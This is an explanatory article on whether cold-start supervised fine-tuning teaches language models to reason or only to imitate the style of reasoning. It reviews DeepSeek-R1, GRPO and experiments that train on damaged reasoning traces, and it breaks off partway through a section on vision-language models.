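# Cold-start fine-tuning of language models: whether it teaches reasoning or only its style, and how to test which

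## The two training stages and what could count as real reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. All the text between the question and the answer is its reasoning trace, which can run to thousands of words for a hard mathematics problem. Such a model starts as a base model, a network trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus (pretraining). Developers then usually put it through two more stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce a fixed set of written-out solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it writes its own attempts at problems with checkable answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. SFT on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning is called cold start.

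Researchers disagree about what the cold start contributes. A model that has imitated ten thousand good solutions will produce text that looks like a good solution. It may have learned a way of working that helps on problems unlike any in the training set, or only the phrasing, the length and the habit of writing "wait" before a second try.

### Learning by imitation

The traces for SFT usually come from another, often stronger, model, the teacher model. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, give the quantity that SFT minimises in its standard form:

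$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y)}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big)$$

θ is the model's adjustable weights, and N is the number of examples in the training set. Each example pairs a question x with a response y, which consists of a reasoning trace followed by an answer. The response has T tokens, each a word or a fragment of one, and y_t is the token at position t. p_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) is the probability that the model gives to the teacher's next token, given the question and the teacher's text so far. The outer sum covers all the examples, and dividing by N gives the average. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the tokens to which the model gave low probability affect training most.

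This sum weights every token equally. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which made the two-stage recipe famous, the mathematics examples average about 6,100 tokens, and only a handful of those are the final answer. A model can therefore greatly reduce the loss by predicting stock phrases, layout and the rhythm of a typical solution, without getting any better at the few tokens that determine whether the solution is correct. Yu and colleagues write in their survey that long traces compel a model to internalise the causal structure of a solution. The formula alone does not establish that, and the survey later collects a good deal of evidence against it. SFT also gives the model no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because during training it always continues from the teacher's text and never from its own.

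### Learning from a checker

RLVR needs no written-out solutions. It needs problems and an automatic checker, such as a program that compares a number with the known answer or runs code against tests. The model makes several complete attempts at each problem (rollouts), and the checker scores them. The most widely copied way of turning those scores into training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used for its R1 models. For each question the model writes G attempts. If attempt i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

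$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where "mean" is the average reward in the group and "std" its standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around that average. Training then raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of attempts with a negative one, within limits that keep each update small.

If four of 16 attempts are correct, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the group gives no signal for updating the model. *Reasoning Curriculum* (Pang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) discards such groups for that reason,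 along with groups in which every attempt succeeds.

The reward depends on the final answer, so a sound derivation and a lucky guess receive the same reward. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already produces at least occasionally, so a cold start may help simply by raising the success rate on hard problems above zero.

### DeepSeek-R1, without a cold start and with one

DeepSeek first trained a model, R1-Zero, without imitation, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. The prompt instructed the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward was the sum of a score for accuracy and a score for using the tags. DeepSeek hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explores, and said that human solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a learner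 would need to see. Over 10,400 training steps, pass@1 (the chance that a single attempt is correct) rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. The traces grew longer, and the model began to re-examine its own steps.

This is weaker evidence for reasoning from scratch than it seems. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model had already been trained on many reasoning traces.

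R1-Zero was also hard to read. It mixed English and Chinese within a trace and followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek therefore added a cold start of a few thousand examples to R1's training. It says in the appendix that the motive was "primarily product-driven", since users prefer a trace that reads like a person thinking in the first person, in one language. To make the examples, DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero attempts per problem and kept those with correct answers and readable text. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, then polished them, while human annotators provided demonstrations of the conversational style and checked the results.

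The full pipeline has four stages. The first is the cold start. The second is reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The third is another round of SFT on about 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of which are reasoning traces sampled from the previous stage. The last is another round of reinforcement learning that also rewards helpfulness and harmlessness. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later version published in *Nature*, gives scores for each stage.

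| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first RL | After second SFT | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, mathematics (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces, programming (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

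A few thousand traces raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0% (second column), before any reinforcement learning on that branch. The traces may have taught the model a good part of what R1-Zero had learned, or they may have brought out an ability the base model already had. The score fits both explanations. Compared with R1-Zero, the cold-started model was less accurate in mathematics and science, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. It did better in programming contests and much better at following instructions.

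Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, another survey, summarise this history by saying that the cold start fixed R1-Zero's problems and improved performance. In the two hardest rows for reasoning that is too generous, since the finished R1 still trails R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA. Nor do the figures isolate the cold start. R1's first reinforcement stage carried the one-language reward, which DeepSeek found slightly harmful to accuracy. It also held attempts to 32,768 tokens, where R1-Zero's limit had doubled to 65,536 late in training, with a jump in its scores at that point. (Such a limit is a token budget: the maximum length a model may write before its attempt ends.)

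### Whether the cold start is still standard

Developers still generally use SFT followed by reinforcement learning, though the sequence may now include more stages or run separately for each subject. Among open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights, *GLM-5* (2026) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agentic tasks (long jobs with tools), then for general behaviour. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) also lists SFT and then reinforcement learning, on text and images together. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts for mathematics, coding and other subjects, each with SFT and then GRPO. A single model then learns from all the experts by on-policy distillation, in which it generates its own text and is trained to bring its token probabilities closer to theirs. A third party's notes on *Kimi K3* describe much the same plan with nine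 experts. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) finds the same basic sequence in R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, although they name their stages differently. It adds that at the largest scale the two stages repeat, each supplying material to the next.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, departs from this order. For its largest model, reinforcement learning starts directly after mid-training, a late phase of next-token prediction on selected data, and SFT comes last to fix remaining gaps. But mid-training covered about 1.9 trillion tokens and already included reasoning data and records of agents at work, laid out in the model's chat format. The model therefore still learned to imitate such examples before reinforcement learning, just not in a separate SFT stage. Comparisons of models "with" and "without" a cold start in 2026 have to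 account for what the starting checkpoint was trained on.

Developers' accounts of the stage's purpose have also diverged. *What Broke & Why* says that a model learns form through imitation and judgment through reinforcement. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) calls SFT critical for mastering basic reasoning skills, which reinforcement learning later combines. DeepSeek called R1's cold start a product decision, but in *DeepSeek-V4* it describes SFT as the step that establishes an expert's foundational capabilities.

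*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, states most bluntly that "SFT does more than set the output format." Its evidence is a checkpoint trained with SFT alone that beats the public GLM-4.5-Air, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, by 6.6 and 3.5 points on two years of AIME and by 24.2 on IFBench, a test of instruction following. The checkpoint trails by 5.7 points on GPQA. This compares two finished recipes that used different data. It shows that imitation can produce high scores but leaves open whether the ability behind them is new.

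### Four outcomes in place of one vague question

No measurement corresponds to "real reasoning", so the question has to be split into narrower ones. Researchers can observe four outcomes, and more than one can occur in the same training run.

A model can adopt a format, producing the expected layout and answers the checker can find, without its solutions getting any better. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) measured an extreme case. SFT taught a model with 4 billion parameters to reason inside program code, and its average accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 62.9% for the starting model when prompted to use tools. (A starting model is the model a study begins from, whether or not it has already been tuned.) The drop was by design, according to the paper, and reinforcement learning then added 29.9 points.

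Training can make a model use an ability it already has more often, which is usually called elicitation. Suppose the starting model checks its result in one attempt out of ten, and does so competently. Training that raises this to nine in ten has taught no new skill, yet the scores may rise steeply. Counting the behaviour is therefore only a first step. Pang and colleagues had another language model tag traces for habits such as verification and backtracking (noticing an error and going back). On problems about tables, their Qwen model with a cold start and mixed-subject reinforcement learning backtracked about as often as one that had also had a stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics, but it scored between 0.6 and 5.3 points lower on the three table benchmarks. They take this as a sign that a model quickly copies the surface of a reasoning pattern during a cold start, and that practice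 on its own attempts makes the pattern useful.

A model can become more reliable by making fewer mistakes with the same method. R1-Zero still had room for this after training, since its AIME score rose from 77.9% with a single answer to 86.7% with the most common of 16 answers. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that training the open-weight model GLM 4.6 on simulated customer support raised the share of tasks it solved on all three of three runs from 9.3% to 17.6%. A near doubling like this can come from a moderate improvement on each run, because a task with a 45% chance of success per run has a 9% chance of three successes in a row, and a task with a 56% chance per run has an 18% chance.

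Finally, acquisition means that a model can solve new kinds of problem, which its starting model could not solve in practice. The qualifier "in practice" is needed because a model that samples enough attempts will eventually get some answers right by luck. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Researchers dispute both how to estimate it and how large k should be for the result to prove anything.

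Problems from the same source as the training problems are in-distribution, and problems that differ from them in rules, subject or difficulty are out-of-distribution. A generalisable gain in reasoning is any of the last three outcomes, observed out-of-distribution. A new format does not qualify, even if it appears on every kind of problem. Acquisition is not necessary. If a model trained on algebra now checks its work in chemistry too, that gain is generalisable even if the model always knew how to check. Acquisition is not sufficient either, since a model can learn a new procedure that works for only one family of puzzles.

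### Why a rising reward fits all four

Suppose a model trains on 100 equations such as √(x + 6) = x, and its average reward rises from 0.25 to 0.75 during training. Squaring both sides of this equation gives two candidates, 3 and −2, but only 3 solves the original, because a square root is never negative. Each row below shows a different way training could produce exactly that reward curve.

| Outcome | Before training | After training | Measurement that would expose it |
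|---|---|---|---|
| New format | Right root on 75 equations, but on 50 of them the checker cannot find it in the text | The same 75 roots, all where the checker looks | Regrade the old attempts by hand |
| Old ability, more often | Puts both candidates back into 25 equations and is right each time; elsewhere reports both | Does so on 75 | Count the substitutions, and the accuracy when they occur |
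| More reliable | Substitutes on all 100, with an arithmetic slip on 75 | Slips on 25 | Accuracy among attempts that use the same method |
| New kind of problem | Only tries whole numbers, which works on 25; never squares, in thousands of attempts | Squares the equation, and solves 50 that have no whole-number answer | Sample the starting model many times on those 50 |

The reward curve and the score on fresh equations of the same type are identical in every row. In the last history, GRPO also gets no learning signal from the 75 equations that the model never solves, because all attempts fail and all advantages are zero. The model has to get squaring from a cold start that demonstrates it, a rare lucky attempt, or practice on other problems that contain the pieces.

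### The main positions

Yu and colleagues give the most useful overview of the disagreement. The positions overlap more than you would think from their slogans, partly because the people who hold them look at different outcomes.

The first view is that SFT imitates. Yu and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues in which as few as ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning scores, which suggests that the improvement came from the form of the examples. The slogan for this view, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", comes from Chu and colleagues, who found that out-of-distribution accuracy fell as SFT went on.

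Other researchers think SFT transfers under the right conditions. Ren and colleagues found that out-of-distribution scores fall and then recover if training continues long enough, so researchers who stop training early will see a failure to transfer. Long traces, good data and a strong base model also appear to matter. Lin and colleagues report that SFT with varied prompts can generalise better than reinforcement learning.

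A third view is that training mostly elicits abilities the base model already has. Yue and colleagues are the best-known proponents. In their experiments, RLVR raised pass@1, but the base model caught up when both models had many attempts per problem. Their scepticism is about reinforcement learning, though, and Yu and colleagues count Yue's group among those who find that SFT can enlarge the set of problems a model can solve.

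The fourth position is that reinforcement learning can build new procedures. Hu and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who found solutions after reinforcement learning that the base model did not produce. They also cite controlled experiments by Yuan and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning generalised out-of-distribution when the earlier SFT had taught separate basic skills, but did poorly when SFT had used whole reasoning traces. If this holds outside artificial tasks, whether reinforcement learning can build new procedures depends on the content of the cold start.

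Much of the evidence on all sides is correlational, as Yu and colleagues warn. A study that lengthens its traces usually also changes the structure of the reasoning, the token budget and the teacher, and any of these could explain the gain.

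## What a model copies from reasoning traces: experiments with damaged examples

Researchers can partly overcome the limits of the correlational evidence that Yu and colleagues warn about by damaging a single property of a set of reasoning traces, training the same model on the damaged copy, and measuring how much of the improvement remains. If a model improves just as much on traces with wrong answers as on traces with right ones, it did not need the right answers. Since early 2025, research teams have damaged the answers, the digits, the order of the steps, and even the match between a trace and its problem, and the models have often improved anyway. These experiments support a weaker claim than some teams' conclusion that SFT teaches little more than the look of a solution, mainly because a model that could already reason would improve on damaged traces in much the same way.

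Each experiment yields three scores: the starting model's score, the score after training on clean traces, and the score after training on damaged ones. The useful quantity is the share of the gain that survives the damage:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{damaged} - \text{start}}{\text{clean} - \text{start}}$$

If training on the clean traces added only ten points, a loss of three points is 30% of that gain, even though it is small relative to a score of 66.

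### Damaging long traces

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest set of such experiments. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, and trained it on traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. These traces run to thousands of tokens and include false starts, checks and changes of approach. SFT on 4,618 of them, all with correct answers, raised the average over four mathematics benchmarks from 56.7 to 66.3.

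The team then trained the same starting model on damaged versions of the training data. Some versions damaged the content. One used an equal number of traces that ended in a wrong answer, another replaced digits with random ones, and a third removed phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively". The rest damaged the structure. A language model split each trace into steps wherever there was backtracking, self-checking or a change of direction. The team then deleted steps, shuffled them, or replaced them with steps from other correct traces. In these versions, the team left the solution after each trace unchanged.

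| Damage to the traces | Average score | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | 67% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 | 78% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | 55% |
| All digits random | 2.7 | none |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0 | 66% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 | 58% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 | 5% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | none |
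| 33% of steps deleted | 62.3 | 58% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 | none |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | none |
| All steps replaced from other traces | 44.5 | none |

The paper's subtitle is "Structure, not content, is what matters!" Its experiments give good evidence that structure matters. Every structural change that affected at least two thirds of the steps eliminated nearly all of the gain from fine-tuning, and most left the model worse than it was before.

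The second half of that claim is too strong. Training on traces with wrong answers reduced the gain by a third, though some of that could be noise. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the four-benchmark average by 0.8 points. Removing 20% of the keywords gave a lower average (62.3) than removing all of them (63.0), which is hard to explain unless differences of a few points are partly luck. Traces with wrong answers also tend to come from harder problems, so this comparison may have changed difficulty as well as correctness.

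A model copes with 70% random digits but collapses at 100%, and the digit frequencies may explain why. If 70% of the digits are replaced with random ones from 0 to 9, the correct digit still appears in its place with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, while each of the nine others appears with probability 0.07. SFT pushes the model's predictions towards those frequencies, so the correct digit is still about five times as likely as any other. When all the digits are random, each has probability 0.1, and the model learns to write arbitrary numbers, including in its final answers. This calculation is idealised, since the damage also affects the earlier digits on which each prediction depends. But it suggests that the model at 70% was still learning from mostly recoverable arithmetic, so its success shows that it tolerates noise but doesn't show that the content of the traces is unimportant.

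### Longer answers with more "wait"

After training on examples with 67% of the steps deleted, the model wrote like a reasoning model but scored lower on average than before. Li and colleagues report that it used 45 times as many reasoning keywords and 9 times as many tokens, though the keyword ratio means little because the starting model used almost none. According to the appendix, its answers on AIME went from about 825 tokens with no keywords to about 6,800 tokens with 90 keywords. It solved three more AIME problems than before, but its accuracy on AMC 2023, an easier competition, fell from 67.5% to 55.0%, and its overall average fell by 3.2 points.

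The team points out that deletion also shortens the traces. The model trained on clean traces wrote about 13,100 tokens per AIME answer, so the damaged model may have done worse because it used fewer tokens to reason. Short answers can't explain the result for shuffled traces. After training on fully shuffled steps, the model wrote more than the clean one, about 18,100 tokens and 210 keywords per AIME answer, but solved 7 of the 30 problems where the clean one solved 12. More than 92% of its answers opened with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. It also referred to calculations and cases that it had never written down.

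Keywords and length are therefore not enough to produce the gain. The keywords are also mostly unnecessary, since training on traces without them still produced about two thirds of it.

Traces with more exploration are not always better, either. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, compared SFT on traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The DeepSeek traces gave a much lower training loss but worse results on reasoning benchmarks. Removing the most frequently branching DeepSeek traces raised the average score over five benchmarks by 3.6 points. A model seems to need steps that follow from one another, and frequent changes of direction can disrupt that sequence.

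### Damaging ten short solutions

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used far less data in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ten worked solutions, going through the set 20 times. The solutions came from the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which writes in a concise, orderly style. The average score over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8 to 64.0. Five runs with different random sets of ten gave almost the same scores, so the choice of problems hardly mattered.

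| Ten examples with | Average score | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 64.0 | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 62.6 | 94% |
| Steps out of order | 52.4 | 56% |
| Garbled characters | 51.6 | 53% |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7 | 34% |
| Final answers only | 8.3 | none |

Ten examples cannot contain much mathematics, yet the team never beat the average it got with ten, even using sets of up to 2,500 examples per source. It concluded that most of the improvement is format alignment, meaning that the model imitates the structure of a solution without acquiring deeper reasoning.

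Yang and colleagues use "format" to mean the whole step-by-step solution procedure, not just the layout. If a model gets more problems right because it starts working them out in steps, that is elicitation, and it could well generalise. Imitating a procedure can have a large effect, good or bad. In the answers-only row, the model copied the habit of answering without working and lost most of the ability it had before training.

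### Why shuffling did more harm in one study

Shuffling all the steps eliminated the entire gain from the long traces and a little under half of the gain from the short solutions. This is probably mainly because the steps in a long exploratory trace constantly refer back to earlier ones, such as trying a second approach because the first one failed, checking a result just obtained, or starting "Case 2" after "Case 1". Shuffling separates these steps from the reasons for them, so a model trained on the shuffled traces learns to take the steps without reasons. A short solution has fewer steps, and many of them are lines of algebra that make sense alone. Even out of order, they teach the model to write out some steps and then put its answer in a box.

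The two experiments also differ in the amount of training. Ten examples may be enough to change a model's habits but too few to teach it to be incoherent, whereas 4,618 shuffled traces give it many examples of incoherence to learn from.

The starting models matter too. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already wrote orderly solutions, so disordered examples could only make it worse. Its average fell from 56.7 to 43.8 even when Li and colleagues trained it on 4,600 undamaged short solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was an untuned base model that improved with almost any demonstration of the expected form, which could offset the harm from shuffling. Neither team shuffled ten long traces or several thousand short solutions, so it is unclear how much each explanation contributes.

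### How wrong a wrong-answer trace is

A wrong final answer is a mild form of damage, though several of these studies use it as a way of removing good reasoning. For *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) manually read small samples of traces generated by a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Six of ten traces with wrong answers had only minor errors, and four of ten with right answers were fundamentally flawed. In one of the flawed traces, the model had to count the ways to choose four courses under certain conditions. It set up overlapping cases, counted three ways in each, and reached the correct total of nine by accident.

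The team also had the Gemma model write solutions that were flawed throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with correct ones. The team then trained a small base model, Gemma-2-2B, on each mixture and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy reached 23% with only correct traces, 18% with a quarter of the traces flawed, 14% with half, 12% with three quarters and 8% with all of them. Before this training, the model scored 12% without worked examples in its prompt. These are the best test scores from each run, which inflates every figure, but accuracy fell steadily as the share of flawed traces rose, so content does matter when the flaws are extensive enough.

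Ordinary wrong-answer traces (19%) did slightly better than correct solutions written by people (17%). Chandra and colleagues think this is because models learn more easily from text resembling their own output. The human solutions were less predictable to the model, with a much higher loss at the start of training (0.86 against 0.58). When the larger Gemma model paraphrased them without changing the mathematics, accuracy rose to 20%. So an experiment that replaces correct human text with incorrect machine text changes both its correctness and its similarity to the model's own output, and the benefit of greater similarity can hide the harm done by the errors.

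*Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) goes further, reporting that training only on wrong-answer traces often beats training only on correct ones when the model is tested outside the training subject. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on mathematics traces, averaged 53.5% in mathematics with either set, but on general reasoning tests it averaged 66.2% with the wrong-answer set and 51.4% with the correct-answer set. The team suggests that mistakes are more varied, which makes the model less likely to memorise a narrow template.

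The makeup of the wrong-answer set makes this hard to accept as it stands. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the errors, and it put 2,599 of the 3,660 wrong mathematics traces in a category called "Evaluation System", which suggests a fault in the grading. If the classification is accurate, most of the "wrong" traces may have contained sound reasoning. In a second set, drawn from general-knowledge questions, under a quarter of the errors were in this category, and logical errors were the largest group. Training on wrong answers from that set gave an average advantage of only about 2 points on mathematics, which was the new subject in that case.

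### Traces that belong to another problem

The most severe test replaces each trace with one unrelated to the question. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) did this with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces were logs of A\*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. A program can replay such a log and check every operation. The team trained models of about 380 million parameters from random weights on 500,000 mazes. The "swapped" models received each maze with its correct path but the search log of a different maze.

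On new mazes of the type used in training, a model trained on paths alone solved 10.0%, a model trained on correct logs solved 79.9%, and a swapped model solved 83.3%, though the swapped model never produced a valid log. In a second pair of models, trained on open, cave-like mazes, the swapped model solved 89.1% and the model trained on correct logs solved 56.2%. A repeat with new random weights gave a similar gap. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the first swapped model still did better, solving 99.5% compared with 89.6% for the model trained on correct logs.

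Elicitation cannot explain these gains, because a network with random weights has no earlier ability to draw on. The models trained on swapped logs learned to solve mazes without learning A\*. It is unclear what the irrelevant logs contributed. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the extra text works like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, regardless of what it means to a human reader. Consistency may also matter, since models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped logs did worse than those trained on either kind alone.

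The result looks much weaker in a pretrained model. The same team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes, with the logs written out in English.

| Training for Qwen3-8B | Same type of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Open, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% |
| Paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct logs and paths | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped logs and paths | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

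Valmeekam and colleagues describe this as largely consistent with their main finding, because training on the swapped logs greatly improves on the untrained model. But training on the paths alone improves on it slightly more. Adding swapped logs to the paths gives no gain in any of these three columns, while adding correct logs gives a gain of 21 points on the mazes with long corridors.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows where irrelevant traces stop working. The researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems, for which they could set the number of operations needed. Models trained on swapped traces still answered 82% of problems from the training range correctly. They solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only about 30% of those with eleven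 and about 20% of those with fifteen. On problems longer than any in training, they scored 16–20%, while always answering zero would score about 15%. A model trained on valid traces scored 98.8% at fifteen operations and 58.0% at 23.

Plausibly, a small network can solve a short problem without using the written steps, so nonsense steps do no harm, but it needs the steps for longer problems. This may also explain why damaged traces did so little harm on the mazes, since the answer to a maze is itself a sequence of moves and the model can work through the problem while writing it.

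Lighter damage had almost no effect, even on the longest problems. When Puduppully and colleagues shuffled tokens in the training traces at a rate of 10%, the model scored 60.1% on problems with 23 operations, about the same as the model trained on undamaged traces, although none of the traces it wrote passed the checker. At a rate of 30%, the score fell to 27.8%.

### Mimicry, elicitation and a low starting score

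Mimicry and elicitation both predict that damaging the content of the traces will do little harm, so this kind of experiment cannot distinguish between them. The content doesn't matter if the model copies only the style of a trace, or if the trace prompts it to use an ability it already has, because the model then supplies its own content.

The gain itself is harder to explain as mimicry. Benchmarks count correct final answers, and a model that has learned only to sound like a mathematician should not produce more of them. Its score might still rise, however, if the checker missed correct answers before fine-tuning. In that case, training on any examples with clearly marked answers would raise the score.

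The results of Yang and colleagues show signs of this. They measured the base model Qwen2.5-7B at 65.8% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and at 88.6% after training on ten examples. But the developer reports 85.4% for the untrained model in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), so nearly all of the 23-point gain may have come from recovering what the model could already do with a better prompt. Yang and colleagues also give two different untrained scores on the College Math benchmark, 21.6% and 37.5%, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model in their main experiment. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, by contrast, averaged 59.2% both before and after training. The base models in Tian and colleagues' study have the same problem. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.47% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, where guessing would give around 10%.

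Li and colleagues' starting model scored 84.8% on MATH-500, so it could clearly present an answer, and SFT on clean traces still raised its AIME score from 5 problems to 12. Elicitation therefore explains the gain better than a low start does. The team sampled many answers per problem from models that had not been fine-tuned and used a perfect checker to choose the best. Fine-tuning on long traces raised accuracy to about the level these models reached with 2 to 16 attempts. Models that did poorly even with several attempts, such as Llama 3.1 8B, also gained little from fine-tuning. This is suggestive, but matching averages do not prove that the same problems were solved, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included some of the benchmark questions.

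The decisive experiment would damage traces for problems that the starting model cannot solve in any reasonable number of attempts, so that it could not repair the damage from what it already knows. The closest existing test uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. In experiments by Chandra and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved none of the puzzles without worked examples in the prompt and 9% with four. Fine-tuning on traces with wrong answers raised this to 18%, and fine-tuning on correct ones raised it to 34%. Correctness mattered far more here than on the school mathematics that the model already knew, where neither kind of trace helped much.

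## When imitated reasoning makes a model worse

Training on traces that are coherent and end in the right answer can still lower a model's score, in two ways. When a strong teacher model writes "wait", there is often an error nearby to fix. SFT trains the student to write "wait" in similar places, whether or not the student can find one. SFT also leaves the student without practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

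### Reflection that catches nothing

A small calculation shows how copied reflection can do harm. Suppose a model makes an error at each step with probability e, its checks catch a share c of those errors, and any uncaught error spoils the answer. The chance that a trace of n steps ends correctly is then

$$P = \big(1 - e(1-c)\big)^n$$

With an error rate of e = 0.01 per step, a ten-step answer without any checks is right 90% of the time. A 60-step trace is right 94% of the time if its checks catch nine errors in ten, 74% if they catch half, and 55% if they catch none. A student that copies the length of its teacher's traces but checks poorly does worse than it did with short answers.

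In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on correct DeepSeek-R1 traces for mathematics problems. After training on 8,000 traces, Gemma-3-1B kept only about a quarter of its original score, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%. In the Qwen models, the share of answers containing reflection rose from under 5% to about 75%. They also tested the models on plain arithmetic with 5 to 15 operations, which requires no choice of strategy. Answers from Qwen2.5-7B grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, and its accuracy dropped by 30%.

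Training on more traces usually restored the lost accuracy. Qwen2.5-14B passed its original score after 16,000 traces and the 1.5-billion-parameter model after 32,000, but the smallest Qwen model still scored 11% after 220,000, compared with 14% before training. Answers also became shorter as accuracy recovered. Luo and colleagues suspect that models copy the surface of a long trace first and its structure later. The small runs also had much noisier updates, which could be a simpler explanation for part of the effect. Every run made roughly 3,000 to 4,000 updates at the same peak learning rate, but each update averaged over 8 traces in the smallest run and 128 in the two largest.

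Some of the long failures are long because the model repeats itself. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on long DeepSeek traces, repetition accounted for more than 60% of wrong answers, according to *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025). Ren and colleagues also report that weaker models copy verbosity.

Length alone does not explain the harm. Li, Xi and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b as teachers, using correct traces for the same problems. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.5% after training on the DeepSeek traces and 50.5% after training on the gpt-oss traces. Allowing longer answers at test time did not close the gap. Removing the longest fifth of the DeepSeek traces lowered other student models' scores by 2.9 to 6.5 points.

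Of the two teachers, DeepSeek changed direction more often. A language model labelled each step, and 33.3% of the DeepSeek steps proposed a new idea, compared with 22.5% for gpt-oss. After one proposal, the next DeepSeek step was another proposal 53% of the time, so DeepSeek dropped many ideas before it was clear whether they worked. The students learned to do the same, and sometimes proposed an idea they had already abandoned.

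### Errors the student never had to fix

At test time, a model has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how earlier mistakes affect later accuracy by planting errors in the record of a model's previous turns on a long task. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models were affected too. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the record had no errors, so the length of the record had a separate effect.

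The Qwen3 "thinking" models did not have this weakness. The paper points out that they were trained with reinforcement learning, which would fit the idea that models learn to recover by practicing on their own attempts. But these models also write out new reasoning at each turn, and their training included a cold start, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning made the difference. It does show that a cold start doesn't rule out good recovery later.

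### Pseudo reasoning paths

The best-known case against imitation comes from vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. In *SFT or RL?*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) coined the phrase "pseudo reasoning paths" for traces that resemble those of a model trained by reinforcement learning but contain hesitant, uninformative or wrong steps. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on three sets of examples and tested it on six visual mathematics and logic benchmarks.

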